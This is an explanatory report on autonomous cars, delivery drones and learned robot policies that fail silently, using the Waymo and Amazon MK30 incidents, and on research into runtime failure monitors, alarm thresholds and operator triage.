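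As an invented example, suppose ten cars reach the same freeway closure, and on average a car drives into a closure once in 1,000 encounters. If the errors are independent, as they roughly are among human drivers, the chance that two or more of the ten drive in is about 1 in 22,000. If instead the cars' shared software misreads one closure in 1,000 and handles the rest perfectly, all ten cars drive in once in 1,000 closures. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so a company that looked only at that rate could not tell the two fleets apart.

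The five events in Phoenix on April 19 and the seven cars in the Bay Area on May 18 look much more like the second fleet. The match is inexact because Waymo did not report how many of the cars met the same closure or how many others drove past it correctly.

The cars' own confidence would not reveal such a fault either. If one car's software calculates a 98% chance that a lane is open, a second car with the same software will calculate about the same figure from the same view, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The triage layer would also have difficulty detecting the fault, because seven cars that have entered a work zone without calling for help look the same to an operator as seven cars driving normally.

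Evidence from outside the cars can settle the question. In Austin, it came from cameras on the school buses. In Phoenix, the closures were planned, so they were on record before the cars arrived. Waymo's later changes included procedures for better identifying planned work zones.

Because the cars share software, one update can correct all of them within days. But an update can spread a new fault just as widely, as Waymo's August release did.

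### Waymo's crash record as a defence

Asked about the school bus investigation, a Waymo spokesperson told CBS News that the company's cars have a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers and a twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians. Waymo also said that its November fix had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

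Waymo's safety record is a good reason not to take its cars off the road altogether. If Waymo had withdrawn them at school hours, people would have made many of the same trips in cars with human drivers, who have more injury crashes on average and also pass school buses. School transport officials estimate from surveys that drivers in the United States illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year, Education Week reported, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were ordinary passenger cars.

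It is much weaker evidence about the school bus fault, because crash records don't include passes that hit nobody. Each pass could still have a fairly high chance of a collision. Even if one pass in 20 hit a child, 24 passes would end without a collision about 29% of the time. Rare scenes also have little effect on an average over millions of miles, so a fleet can have an excellent overall record and still handle one kind of scene badly.

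Waymo argued more specifically in its recall filing to NHTSA that a car's sensors and its ability to avoid people remained fully functional while it drove past a bus. That is a second layer of protection, and it may be part of why nobody was hurt. It is weakest when a child steps out from in front of a bus, which is also when the law is most useful, because the child may be hidden from the car's sensors until there is no room left to stop.

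Checking the claim that the cars do better than human drivers around buses requires knowing how often the cars meet a stopped bus, so that their passes can be expressed as a rate. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number in December 2025.

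## The Amazon delivery drones that concluded they had landed, December 2024

On December 16, 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones cut their motors in mid-air at the company's test site in Pendleton, Oregon, because their software had registered a landing. Both fell about 200 feet without injuring anyone. The drones' software registered that the flight had ended normally, whereas in most of the Waymo cases the software probably just failed to register a problem.

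Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) carries Bloomberg's account, which draws on NTSB documents. Shortly before 10 a.m., the first drone dropped a package at a dummy house, flew back to an asphalt pad and began its landing sequence. At 217 feet it cut power to all six propellers. Four minutes later a second drone did the same at 183 feet, over a taxiway. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 217 feet takes about 3.7 seconds and ends at about 80 mph, so even an operator who was watching would have had almost no time to act.

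### What caused the shutdown

The NTSB gives the probable cause of one of the two crashes as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" that led to a loss of power in flight, according to the copy of the record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) reports that the agency also told the New York Post that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down".

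According to Bloomberg, the drones measured their height with laser sensors, or lidar, and the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying through light rain, but according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day.

Both accounts could be right. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) on a later crash at Pendleton uses weather data recorded 20 minutes after the event at an airport station a nautical mile away. If the December report used the same station, its data could easily have missed a light shower over the test range.

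| Step | Where the evidence comes from | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| A recent software update gave a wrong altitude | NTSB probable cause | Established |
| The wrong reading came from the lidar | Bloomberg, from NTSB documents | Well supported |
| Rain confused the lidar | Bloomberg, from NTSB documents | Disputed by FLYING |
| The software registered a landing | NTSB statement to the New York Post | Established |
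| The motors lost power in flight | NTSB probable cause | Established |

Rain would make this a case of distribution shift, in which the updated software handled the weather badly. If the air was dry, the update gave false readings in ordinary conditions, which would be a simpler software error. The two failures happened within four minutes of each other, which is equally consistent with a passing shower and a shared bug.

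### Why the drones raised no alarm

A landing routine has to stop the propellers because blades that keep spinning on the ground can injure people or tip the drone over. According to the published account, the lidar gave a false height, and the software then registered a touchdown and stopped the motors. Both responses were correct for the data the software received.

A robot's software usually raises an alarm when something departs from the plan, such as a motor losing power in cruise. During a landing, the plan is for the height to reach zero and the motors to stop, so the false reading matched the plan. No check that took its height from the same reading could have given a warning.

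The drones probably had evidence on board that they had not landed. Flight controllers nearly always contain accelerometers, which read close to zero in free fall and one g on a landing pad. But the fall began only after the motors had stopped, and software that has recorded a flight as finished may no longer check for a fall. No public document describes the messages that the drones sent to Amazon's staff. The claim that they sent no help request is an inference from how the shutdown worked.

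Spare motors protect a drone when one motor breaks, but they didn't help in December 2024 either, because the MK30s wrongly registered that they had landed and shut off all six of their motors. DroneXL (2026) reported in September 2026 that Amazon says no single failure can make an MK30 lose control. That was well after the company had changed the drone's altitude sensing.

### The contact switches on the earlier model

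The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had a lidar and two metal prongs under its body. The prongs were squat switches, which are common in aircraft landing gear. The ground pushes them in when the aircraft touches down. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the MK27's software confirmed a landing if two of its three sensors agreed. Amazon's engineers left the switches off the MK30.

Some invented cases show how such a vote works.

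| Situation | Lidar | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the pad, all sensors working | Landed | Landed | Landed | Motors stop, correctly |
| On the pad, one switch jammed | Landed | Landed | In the air | Motors stop, correctly |
| At 217 feet, lidar wrong | Landed | In the air | In the air | Motors run, correctly |
| At 217 feet, ice holding both switches in | In the air | Landed | Landed | Motors stop, wrongly |

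If two more lidars of the same make replaced the switches, the third case could easily come out differently, because all three lidars would be measuring through the same rain with the same updated software and might well all vote to stop the motors. A second identical lidar is still useful when the first one breaks or has dirt on its lens. A switch adds a different kind of evidence because it responds to the drone's weight on the ground, so neither rain nor a lidar update can trigger it at 217 feet.

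The last case shows that switches have weaknesses too. A stricter rule would stop the motors only if the lidar and at least one switch both indicated a landing. That would prevent more false landing detections, but the propellers would also keep running more often after a real landing.

A drone can also crash if its software fails to register a landing. In a test at Pendleton on February 21, 2025, an MK30 struck a cart that staff had placed in the delivery area and came to rest on the ground. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB blamed the drone's failure to keep clear of the cart and did not explain the climb. One guess is that the software still treated the drone as flying.

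Three unnamed people told Bloomberg that the missing switches might have prevented the December crashes. DroneDJ's retelling makes the claim stronger, stating that the absence of the switches "likely" contributed. The NTSB's probable cause does not mention the switches, so the link comes only from reporters and their sources.

Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called Bloomberg's report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She has a point, since the MK30 is a different aircraft and switches might have caused other crashes. But the unnamed sources are probably right about this error. If the MK27's voting rule worked as described, two switches indicating that the drone was airborne would have outvoted one incorrect lidar reading.

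It is unclear why Amazon removed the switches. Bloomberg suggests the reason was cost and weight, or a change in how the drones deliver. Amazon designed the MK27 so it could land in customers' yards, while the MK30 drops its packages from about 13 feet. The MK30 normally touches the ground only at its base, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025). A ground sensor may therefore have seemed less valuable. But every normal flight still ends with a landing, and the first December drone was returning to its pad.

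### Amazon's response and the fix

Amazon paused its customer drone deliveries on January 17, 2025. According to Drone News Africa, spokesperson Sam Stephenson said the December crashes were "not the primary reason" for the pause, and that the company expects such incidents at a closed site where it pushes aircraft past their limits.

A test site is the right place to find a fault like this, but Bloomberg describes no extreme conditions, only a practice delivery and a return flight in light rain. Amazon kept delivering to customers for a month after the crashes. It is not public whether the customers' drones ran the same update.

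Amazon attributed the pause to dust. Flying in the Arizona desert had shown the company that dust could interfere with the altitude sensors, and it wrote in a blog post that this could produce wrong altitude data in "extremely rare cases". Dust and raindrops both scatter laser light, so the dust problem looks closely related to the rain problem that Amazon played down.

The FAA approved Amazon's changes, including those to altitude sensing, on March 12, and customer flights resumed in April. Kudrna said that the drones now combine several sensor inputs, so a stray lidar reading can no longer cause an accident, and that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed switches. She declined to describe how the system works.

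The value of the fix depends on the other inputs. Motor load would be a good one, because a drone's motors carry its whole weight when it hovers and none when it is parked. The software would then need two unrelated errors at once to wrongly conclude that the drone had landed. If the added inputs are all optical, rain or dust might still cause errors in all of them together.

### The MK30's record since the fix

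The known MK30 crashes since then involve objects in the drone's path, and no public account of them describes a false landing. That is fairly good evidence that the fix works, because Amazon says it has delivered hundreds of thousands of packages by drone in 2026, and nearly all of those flights must have ended in a landing.

| Date | Place | What the drones hit |
|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2025 | Tolleson, Arizona | Two drones hit the same crane |
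| November 18, 2025 | Waco, Texas | An internet cable, during the climb after a delivery |
| February 2026 | Richardson, Texas | An apartment building |
| November 20, 2026 | Huntington Woods, Michigan | A fiber-optic cable, during the climb after a delivery |

In Waco the drone made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, an emergency descent to a spot that its sensors register as clear. Jackson and Cooper (2026) report in *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo* that the Michigan drone had just delivered a bottle of shampoo. It lost a propeller, came down on the roof of a neighbor's garage or shed and caught in power lines, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable and crashed*. The FAA is investigating.

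None of these crashes seriously injured anyone, though an MK30 weighs about 80 pounds and has no parachute. Two collisions are known from at least 200,000 deliveries in 2026, which is at most about one per 100,000 if all collisions were made public. At that rate, Amazon's target of 500 million deliveries a year by 2030 would mean as many as 5,000 collisions a year.

The crane strikes also show that news of one robot's failure can travel too slowly to stop the next. According to the NTSB's factual account, reproduced in NTSB Reports (2025), Amazon's ground crew scanned the area for obstructions at about 6:58 a.m. and found none. Workers put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00. The crane operator felt the first drone hit at 9:49, but the second left Amazon's base at 9:56 and reached the crane about two minutes later.

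The crew's scan did not depend on the drones' sensors, but it was out of date within about an hour. The second drone stayed on the ground for seven minutes after the first impact, so anyone who knew of the impact could easily have held it back. The NTSB's account does not cover what Amazon's staff or software registered in those seven minutes.

### A false normal report in the queue

A false "landed" message is harder for a triage layer to handle than a badly rated help request, which at least signals that something needs attention. A landing message is a reason to close any open alert about the drone and stop expecting further messages, so silence after a crash could look like a normal shutdown. The company's logs might even record the flight as a success, as with the warehouse arm that counts a dropped pouch as a good pick.

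Amazon says it makes thousands of drone deliveries a day. If 3,000 flights a day end with a landing message and one message a year is false, about 1 in 1.1 million is false. The false message has the same contents as the true ones, so a ranking program that reads only the message has to give it the same urgency score. Raising the score for all landings would give operators too many alerts to handle. Checking a random 1% of landings would take 30 checks a day and have a 1% chance of including the false one.

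The triage layer needs evidence independent of the drone's altitude reading to detect the false landing message. For example, a scale under the landing pad would register no weight. The usual descent time might also be enough. If a drone normally takes 20 seconds to descend from 217 feet, a landing message sent from that height is 20 seconds early.

Neither check would have saved the first drone at Pendleton, which had less than four seconds. The second flew for another four minutes. Staff at the test site may well have seen the first drone fall, but staff at a base that serves a whole suburb might learn of a crash only from the message. A quick check there could keep other drones with the same software in the air for a while, though they would still need a way to land without triggering the same shutdown.

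## Monitors that try to detect when a learned robot policy is failing

The Amazon drones failed at detecting a landing, a step that engineers could identify in advance and could have guarded with a second sensor. A learned policy is harder to protect because it is usually one large neural network, with no separate line of code for "grasped" or "finished" where an engineer could add a check. Researchers have therefore built runtime monitors that watch the policy's behavior as a whole. An alarm from such a monitor could trigger a call for help when the robot would otherwise fail silently. The main experiments use robot arms, many of them simulated, so applying the results to cars and drones requires extrapolation.

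### A policy always produces an action

A neural network runs a fixed series of calculations, so it returns numbers for any image of the right size. Many recent policies start each decision from random numbers and refine them in several steps into a movement that suits the scene. They produce a movement whether the camera shows a familiar cardboard box, an unfamiliar plastic pouch or only darkness because the lens is covered. A policy has no output that means "this scene is too strange to act on" unless its designers add one.

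The problem is worst for vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their makers intend them to handle tasks outside their training, where they often fail. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) puts typical success rates at 80% to 90% on familiar tasks and 30% to 60% on new ones.

Because the start is random, a simple monitor could draw several movements from the same image and treat a wide spread as a warning. But a wide spread can be harmless. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a good policy will produce some movements of each kind. The monitor can also miss failures, because a bad policy may produce the same wrong movement every time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) tested this measure on two simulated robots that had to close boxes of unfamiliar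 sizes. The measure caught 28% of the failures.

### Sentinel: comparing plans and watching for progress

Agia's dissertation also describes Sentinel, a monitor that a Stanford group first published in 2024. Its results are dated because the group relied largely on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but they still show why one kind of check is not enough.

Sentinel's first part, STAC, measures how much a policy's successive plans disagree. These policies plan a short batch of movements, carry out the first few, take a new image and plan another batch, so the end of the old batch covers the same moments as the start of the new one. Each time the policy plans, STAC draws many possible batches, compares them with the previous set over the shared moments, and adds the difference to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

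In the invented cases below, a robot's hand should reach an object 12 cm away. Each batch has four positions in centimetres, and the robot carries out two before planning again. For simplicity, each case uses one plan at a time, whereas STAC would compare many.

| Run | Old plan | New plan | Shared moments | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reach | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 6, 8, 10, 12 | 6, 8 and 6, 8 | 0 |
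| Erratic movement | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 6, 8 and 3, 1 | 10 |
| Stall | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4 and 4, 4 | 0 |
| Smooth drift past the object | 12, 14, 16, 18 | 16, 18, 20, 22 | 16, 18 and 16, 18 | 0 |

The stall and the drift get the same perfect score as the normal reach because STAC measures only whether successive plans agree, and they agree very well when a robot steadily does nothing or steadily moves the wrong way. A car that drives smoothly into a closed lane would probably pass such a test too.

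The second part of Sentinel uses a vision-language model, a general AI model that takes images and text. Sentinel sends it a description of the task, the images from the run so far, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with "ok" or "failure". In the stall, the images would show the hand in the same place, with most of the allowed time gone. In the drift, the images would show the hand leaving the object behind. Both runs would give the model enough evidence to answer "failure".

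The model can still misjudge the images. When Agia gave GPT-4o a single image of the box-closing task instead of a video, it labelled every successful run a failure. It also took an average of 14 seconds to reply. Agia considers the delay acceptable because a robot that makes no progress rarely needs urgent help. That is reasonable for a robot arm at a table, but a car can drift smoothly into danger in much less than 14 seconds.

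The group tested Sentinel in three simulated settings and on one real task, in which a mobile robot pushed a chair. On the box-closing task, where most failures were erratic, STAC caught 99% of them and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs. The average alarm came after 7 seconds under ordinary conditions and 15 seconds with unfamiliar boxes. In tests where most robots failed smoothly, STAC alone caught only 44%. Adding the vision-language model raised detection to 93% and increased the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

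With the real chair, STAC caught eight of ten failures and GPT-4o caught nine. Together they caught all ten, after 9.6 seconds on average, with one false alarm in ten successful runs. This is encouraging, but with only ten failures tested, the true detection rate could plausibly be about 70%.

Several rival methods in these tests measured how unfamiliar the camera images were. With boxes of new sizes, these methods raised an alarm in every successful run. The policy often handled unfamiliar boxes, so novelty was a poor sign of failure.

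### SAFE: reading failure from inside the model

Gu and colleagues found that drawing ten plans at every step instead of one made two large vision-language-action models 1.5 and 2.2 times slower, and the original STAC drew 256. Their own monitor, SAFE, feeds the numbers from the model's last internal layer, which the model computes anyway, to a small neural network that outputs a failure score. This adds less than a millisecond.

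The researchers trained the small network on recorded runs, each labelled only as a success or a failure. They had noticed that when one model failed in simulation, its internal numbers moved into a similar region whatever the task. If that held generally, a monitor could learn the region from some tasks and detect failure in others.

In one simulated example, the policy missed its grasp and went on to "place" an object it wasn't holding, much like the warehouse arm that drops a pouch and moves on. The policy's movements continued as if nothing had happened, but its internal numbers changed and SAFE's score rose above the threshold.

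One of the simulators Gu and colleagues used ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last longer than successful ones. This would have inflated every monitor's score, and a monitor that only counted seconds would have scored perfectly. To prevent this, they cut all runs of a task to the same length before scoring.

The results are given as the area under the ROC curve, which is the percent chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would get 50. Across the simulated tests, the version of SAFE that did better on new tasks scored 81 on familiar tasks and 78 on new ones. The best rival method scored 81 and 74, and STAC, with ten plans per step, scored 63 and 65.

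The results on a real arm were much weaker. The team recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, and held back three tasks for testing. SAFE was still the best method on those three, but no method scored above 64. The researchers suspect that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. This is a serious limit, because the method depends on failures sharing a signature, and a robot in service would meet more variety than 13 tasks.

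In simulation, SAFE often raised alarms early in a run, in some cases possibly before the moment a person had marked as the failure. The timing of the alarms depends on the threshold set for raising them.

### How conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold

A monitor raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction can set this threshold from past successful runs so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate.

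Suppose a company records 19 successful runs and notes the highest failure score in each. If a 20th successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The chance that it exceeds all the others is therefore 1 in 20. A threshold at the highest of the 19 scores gives a false alarm in at most 5% of successful runs. In general, with n recorded runs and a target rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest of the n scores, where

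k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 runs and a 5% target, k is 95. The method doesn't require knowing how the policy works or how its scores are distributed, which makes it attractive for neural networks. SAFE uses a version whose threshold changes during a run.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Guaranteeing a low false alarm rate also takes enough successful runs. Agia set the threshold for the chair task from ten successes, and the lowest rate that ten runs can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%. The rate is also an average over all the recorded conditions. If 90% of a warehouse's runs involve boxes and 10% involve pouches, a 5% average could mean no false alarms with boxes and false alarms in half of the successful runs with pouches.

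Distribution shift weakens the guarantee further, because the ranking argument requires the new run to come from the same conditions as the old ones. Suppose each successful run with boxes has a highest score between 2 and 6, and the company sets the threshold at 6. If pouches then arrive and the highest scores of successful runs with them are spread evenly between 4 and 8, half of those runs trigger a false alarm. A shift can also lower the scores of failing runs, so that the monitor misses them.

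Gu and colleagues set SAFE's thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on new ones. The false alarm rate exceeded its target on three of five benchmarks, and none of the methods they compared it with kept to the target consistently either. Companies would most want a monitor in unfamiliar conditions, but the guarantee is least reliable there.

### Monitors that learn only from successes

SAFE needs recorded failures, which take time to collect and can break things. FAIL-Detect, a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, compared several monitors that don't need them, on policies that each performed one task. According to Gu and colleagues, the two best used a neural network to learn what successful runs look like and flag departures from them. Gu's team adapted these two methods to many tasks and even let them learn from failures, but one method's average score fell from 80 on familiar tasks to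 71 on new ones, and the other's fell from 75 to 66.

FIPER, a 2025 method by Römer and colleagues, combines a measure of how unfamiliar the scene is with a measure of how much the policy's possible plans vary. It uses both because neither is a reliable sign of failure on its own.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, follow the same idea at much lower cost. Their first detector measures how far the model's internal numbers lie from those in its training data:

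d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the current set of internal numbers, μ is their average over the training data, and Σ describes how they usually vary. For a single number, the formula gives the distance from the average, divided by the standard deviation and then squared. The second detector is similar to STAC but needs less computation. It compares one old plan with one new plan and divides the mismatch by the robot's speed, because an error of a centimetre matters more in a slow, precise movement. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either detector passes its threshold. It added 1 to 3 milliseconds to decisions that took 77 and 136 milliseconds.

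The team tested two vision-language-action models, X-VLA and π0.5, on six real tasks, with roughly 80 runs for each policy. They set the thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate.

| Task | X-VLA: failures caught | X-VLA: false alarms | π0.5: failures caught | π0.5: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52% | 0% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer | 96% | 7% | 69% | 33% |
| Kitchen | 100% | 14% | 89% | 12% |
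| Stack T | 89% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer | 92% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

For the sixth task, with cups, the paper prints identical figures for both models (96% caught, 8% false alarms), so one of the rows is probably wrong.

Small samples explain part of this very wide range. The team set each threshold from only 20 successful runs. With a 5% target, the formula puts the threshold at the highest of the 20 scores, so one unusually high score can raise it enough that the monitor misses many failures. Few successful runs were left for testing. X-VLA seems to have had only about six on the mixer task, so its 17% false alarm rate probably means one false alarm.

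Seligmann and colleagues compared VLA-FAIL with STAC, FIPER's measure of spread, and a third method that also takes a lot of computation. VLA-FAIL ranked among the three best on nearly every task. The paper combines timing and precision into one score, so VLA-FAIL's alarm times are harder to state. The distance detector usually raised the earlier alarm, while the plan detector raised one only after a mismatch persisted.

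A monitor's performance can also depend heavily on the policy it monitors. On a large simulated benchmark that alters familiar tasks, STAC reached a perfect average precision-recall score of 1.00 with X-VLA but only 0.45 with π0.5. A company that replaces its policy would therefore have to retest its monitor, even if the monitor's code stayed the same.

VLA-FAIL shares STAC's main weakness. Seligmann and colleagues write that it can miss a robot that stops confidently or ignores its instruction, because the plans and the internal numbers may both look normal.

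### Finding the moment of failure

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to learning from failures but changes the training. SAFE's training treats every moment of a failed run as part of the failure, even though a robot that drops a carrot at the last step may have done everything before that correctly. Hide-and-Seek doesn't need anyone to mark when the failure began. Instead, it trains its network to give a failed run a higher peak score than a successful one. It also finds the sharpest rise in a failed run's score and trains the network to make the average score after that point higher than the average before it.

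Park and colleagues compared it with 12 other methods in simulation, and with the ones that need less computation on a real xArm 6 robot arm. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. Guessing gives 0.50. The table includes the stronger version of SAFE in most of these tests.

| Test | Hide-and-Seek, familiar tasks | Hide-and-Seek, new tasks | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks |
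|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 simulation, OpenVLA model | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| LIBERO-10 simulation, π0 model | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| VLABench simulation, π0.5 model | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Real arm, cube tasks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Real arm, kitchen tasks | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

SAFE scored 0.99 on familiar cube tasks but 0.80 on new ones, so testing only on familiar tasks can be misleading. Hide-and-Seek's score dropped less, though it still fell by 0.14 on VLABench. The best method from FAIL-Detect scored 0.66 on familiar tasks and 0.55 on new ones with OpenVLA, and FIPER's measure of spread scored 0.60 on new tasks. Both scores on new tasks are barely better than guessing.

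These scores are averages over thresholds that allow false alarms in 15%, 20% and 25% of successful runs. A balanced accuracy of 0.83 with a false alarm rate of 20% means the monitor catches about 86% of failures. That false alarm rate is fine for comparing methods in a laboratory but would be very high for a working fleet.

Hide-and-Seek's alarms came close to the point where another AI model, working from video, had marked the start of the failure. Park and colleagues also tested a small vision-language model as a monitor. It scored 0.71 to Hide-and-Seek's 0.84, and took 2.3 seconds per judgment rather than a thousandth of a second. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because a single "failure" verdict at any point counted against the whole run, and a larger model might do better. The internal numbers still look like the better source for a fast alarm.

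### Why most alarms can be false

Laboratory tests contain many failures. Agia's chair test had ten failures and ten successes, and Gu and colleagues recorded equal numbers of each on their real robot arm. A company is unlikely to deploy a robot that fails half the time, and when failures are rarer, a monitor with the same error rates will have a larger share of false alarms.

Suppose a robot fails in 1 of 200 runs, and its monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. Over 20,000 runs, the results would be:

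| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run fails | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Run succeeds | 995 | 18,905 | 19,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,085 alarms are real, or about 8%. As a formula, with failure rate p, detection rate d and false alarm rate f,

share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

If the same monitor were used in a laboratory where half the runs fail, 95% of its alarms would be correct.

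An alarm that is right 8% of the time is still useful. Only 0.5% of all runs fail, so a run that sets off the alarm is about 17 times as likely to be a failure as one picked at random. The alarm could reasonably raise a robot's urgency score a little or prompt a quick look at the camera. But it is weak grounds for stopping a robot, and for every real alarm, operators also have to spend time on 11 false ones instead of on other requests.

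The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.45% for half of the alarms to be real. Conformal prediction would need at least about 220 successful runs under the same conditions to guarantee that rate, and the monitor would also miss more failures because of the higher threshold.

### Wrong decisions and failed rescues

A correct alarm helps only if someone or something can act on it. *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested what happens after the alarm. It first examined 193 failed runs of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a vision-language-action model, in simulated kitchens. From these it estimates that 43% of the model's failures involved a wrong decision and not only poor motion. In 24% of failures the robot chose the wrong target, such as the wrong burner knob. In 19% it lost track of the task, for example by starting to stir a pot while one of two pieces of broccoli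 was still on the counter. The estimate covers one policy in one simulator, so the share could be quite different elsewhere.

Most of the monitors have trouble detecting wrong decisions of this kind. A robot that neatly turns the wrong knob has consistent plans, and its internal numbers may look normal. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model specifically for such cases. They took recordings of successful runs and paired half with a similar but wrong instruction, such as "left" for a cube that the robot had turned right. The model judged 90% of the simulated recordings correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and 74% of real-world recordings after a little extra training. Because it judges recordings, these figures don't show whether it would notice an error in time.

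Shen and colleagues' system, RoboHarness-Zero, has a vision-language model check the robot's progress about every eight seconds of simulated motion. If the robot stalls or goes for the wrong object, the model first rewords the instruction. If that fails, the model can briefly move the arm itself and then hand control back.

With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as supervisor, the robot succeeded in 141 of 200 scenes, up from 115 without it. It succeeded in 37 of the 85 scenes it had originally failed, and failed in 11 where it had originally succeeded. Some of this was chance. When the researchers repeated the original instruction at intervals, with no supervisor, the robot succeeded in 17 of the 85 failed scenes and failed in 19 of the other 115. Those 19 included all 11 that the supervised robot failed, so the interventions may not have caused those failures.

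The main limit was recovery after an intervention. In 48 scenes the robot failed both with and without supervision, and the supervisor had intervened in 46 of them. Corrective grasps missed, robots dropped objects, and in some runs the policy could not find its target after regaining control. In a separate check with a weaker supervising model, only 11 of 35 failed attempts recovered after an intervention. With Astra, 20 of 35 did, so better models help, but many detected errors still ended in failure.

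The system was also slow. It spent 87% of its running time waiting for the vision-language model, a delay that would matter much more on a street than in a simulated kitchen.

Shen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soddy and colleagues, *Predictable Before Action, Resistant to Correction*, in which early warning also did not help. The study predicted the failures of a policy called MemoryVLA early, but none of the four interventions it tried reliably improved the success rate. One possible reason is that early warnings often come on tasks the policy cannot do, where extra time changes little. Shen and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. Their system rescued 55% of physical failures on tasks the policy had completed in other runs, but only two of ten on tasks the policy had never been seen to complete.

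Intervention can do harm as well. Shen and colleagues report that another 2026 study, *RESCUE*, restarted runs from the same point with different responses, and found that some alarms came too late and others prompted needless interventions that spoiled a good run. The risk grows as the policy improves, because there are fewer failures to rescue and more successes to spoil. If b is the policy's success rate alone, r the share of its successes that survive supervision and s the share of its failures that supervision rescues, supervision raises the success rate only if

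b × (1 − r) < (1 − b) × s

If supervision rescues 43.5% of failures, as in RoboHarness-Zero, a policy that succeeds 95% of the time must keep about 98% of its successes under supervision to avoid a lower overall success rate. For the robot that fails once in 200 runs, supervision could cause no more than about one in 460 otherwise successful runs to fail.

These studies count a rescue only when the robot completes its task, but sometimes a robot can prevent harm just by stopping. An arm that stops before it drops a glass has failed at its task but done no damage, and the Cruise car needed only to stay where it was. An alarm that just halts the robot avoids the recovery problem, provided the robot can safely stop where it is. Human operators might also rescue more runs than a vision-language model did, though none of these experiments tested that. If operators could only give advice, the policy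 would still have to carry out the correction.

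## Urgency scores learned from operators' past choices

Software still has to rank a runtime monitor's alarm against other requests for an operator's time. One way is to record which robots operators chose to help in the past and train a model to predict those choices. None of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey said whether it uses this method, so the evidence comes from research.

### Inferring a score from people's choices

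Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) worked out the basic method in *Scaled Autonomy*. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its robots just copied the human action recorded in the most similar situation, but its assumptions are unusually easy to inspect.

A person can watch four robots at once and pick the one that most needs help, but can't do this well with twelve. The researchers therefore recorded choices among four robots and used them to rank twelve. They assumed that each robot's state s has a score φ(s), and that the person picks robot i with probability

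P(i) = exp(φ(sᵢ)) / [exp(φ(s₁)) + … + exp(φ(sₙ))]

This is the Luce choice model, in which a robot is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring a point lower. If four robots score 3, 1, 1 and 0, their chances are about 76%, 10%, 10% and 4%. A small neural network learns the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With the larger fleet, software scores every robot and switches the operator to the one with the highest score.

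Only the differences between scores affect each robot's chance of being chosen. Adding 10 points to every robot's score leaves those chances unchanged, so the top score can belong to a robot in danger or to the slowest robot in a fleet with no problems.

The main test used a simulated task in the video game Doom. Each robot had to cross three linked rooms to a goal while avoiding hazards and collecting health packs. At first, a program stood in for the operator. With twelve robots, the learned score picked the same robot as this program 79% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. An ordinary classifier, trained to separate chosen robots from unchosen ones, matched the program only 32% of the time. It treated every unchosen robot as needing no help, even though the operator might have been busy helping a robot in worse trouble.

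Twelve people then managed twelve robots, with and without the learned ranking. Their teams earned significantly more reward with the ranking. They also found the work easier with it, though after seeing their results they felt about equally successful either way. In a small demonstration with real wheeled robots, one of the researchers supplied choices between two robots, and the score learned from them helped the same researcher complete more laps with three robots.

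### Ranking by failure and uncertainty

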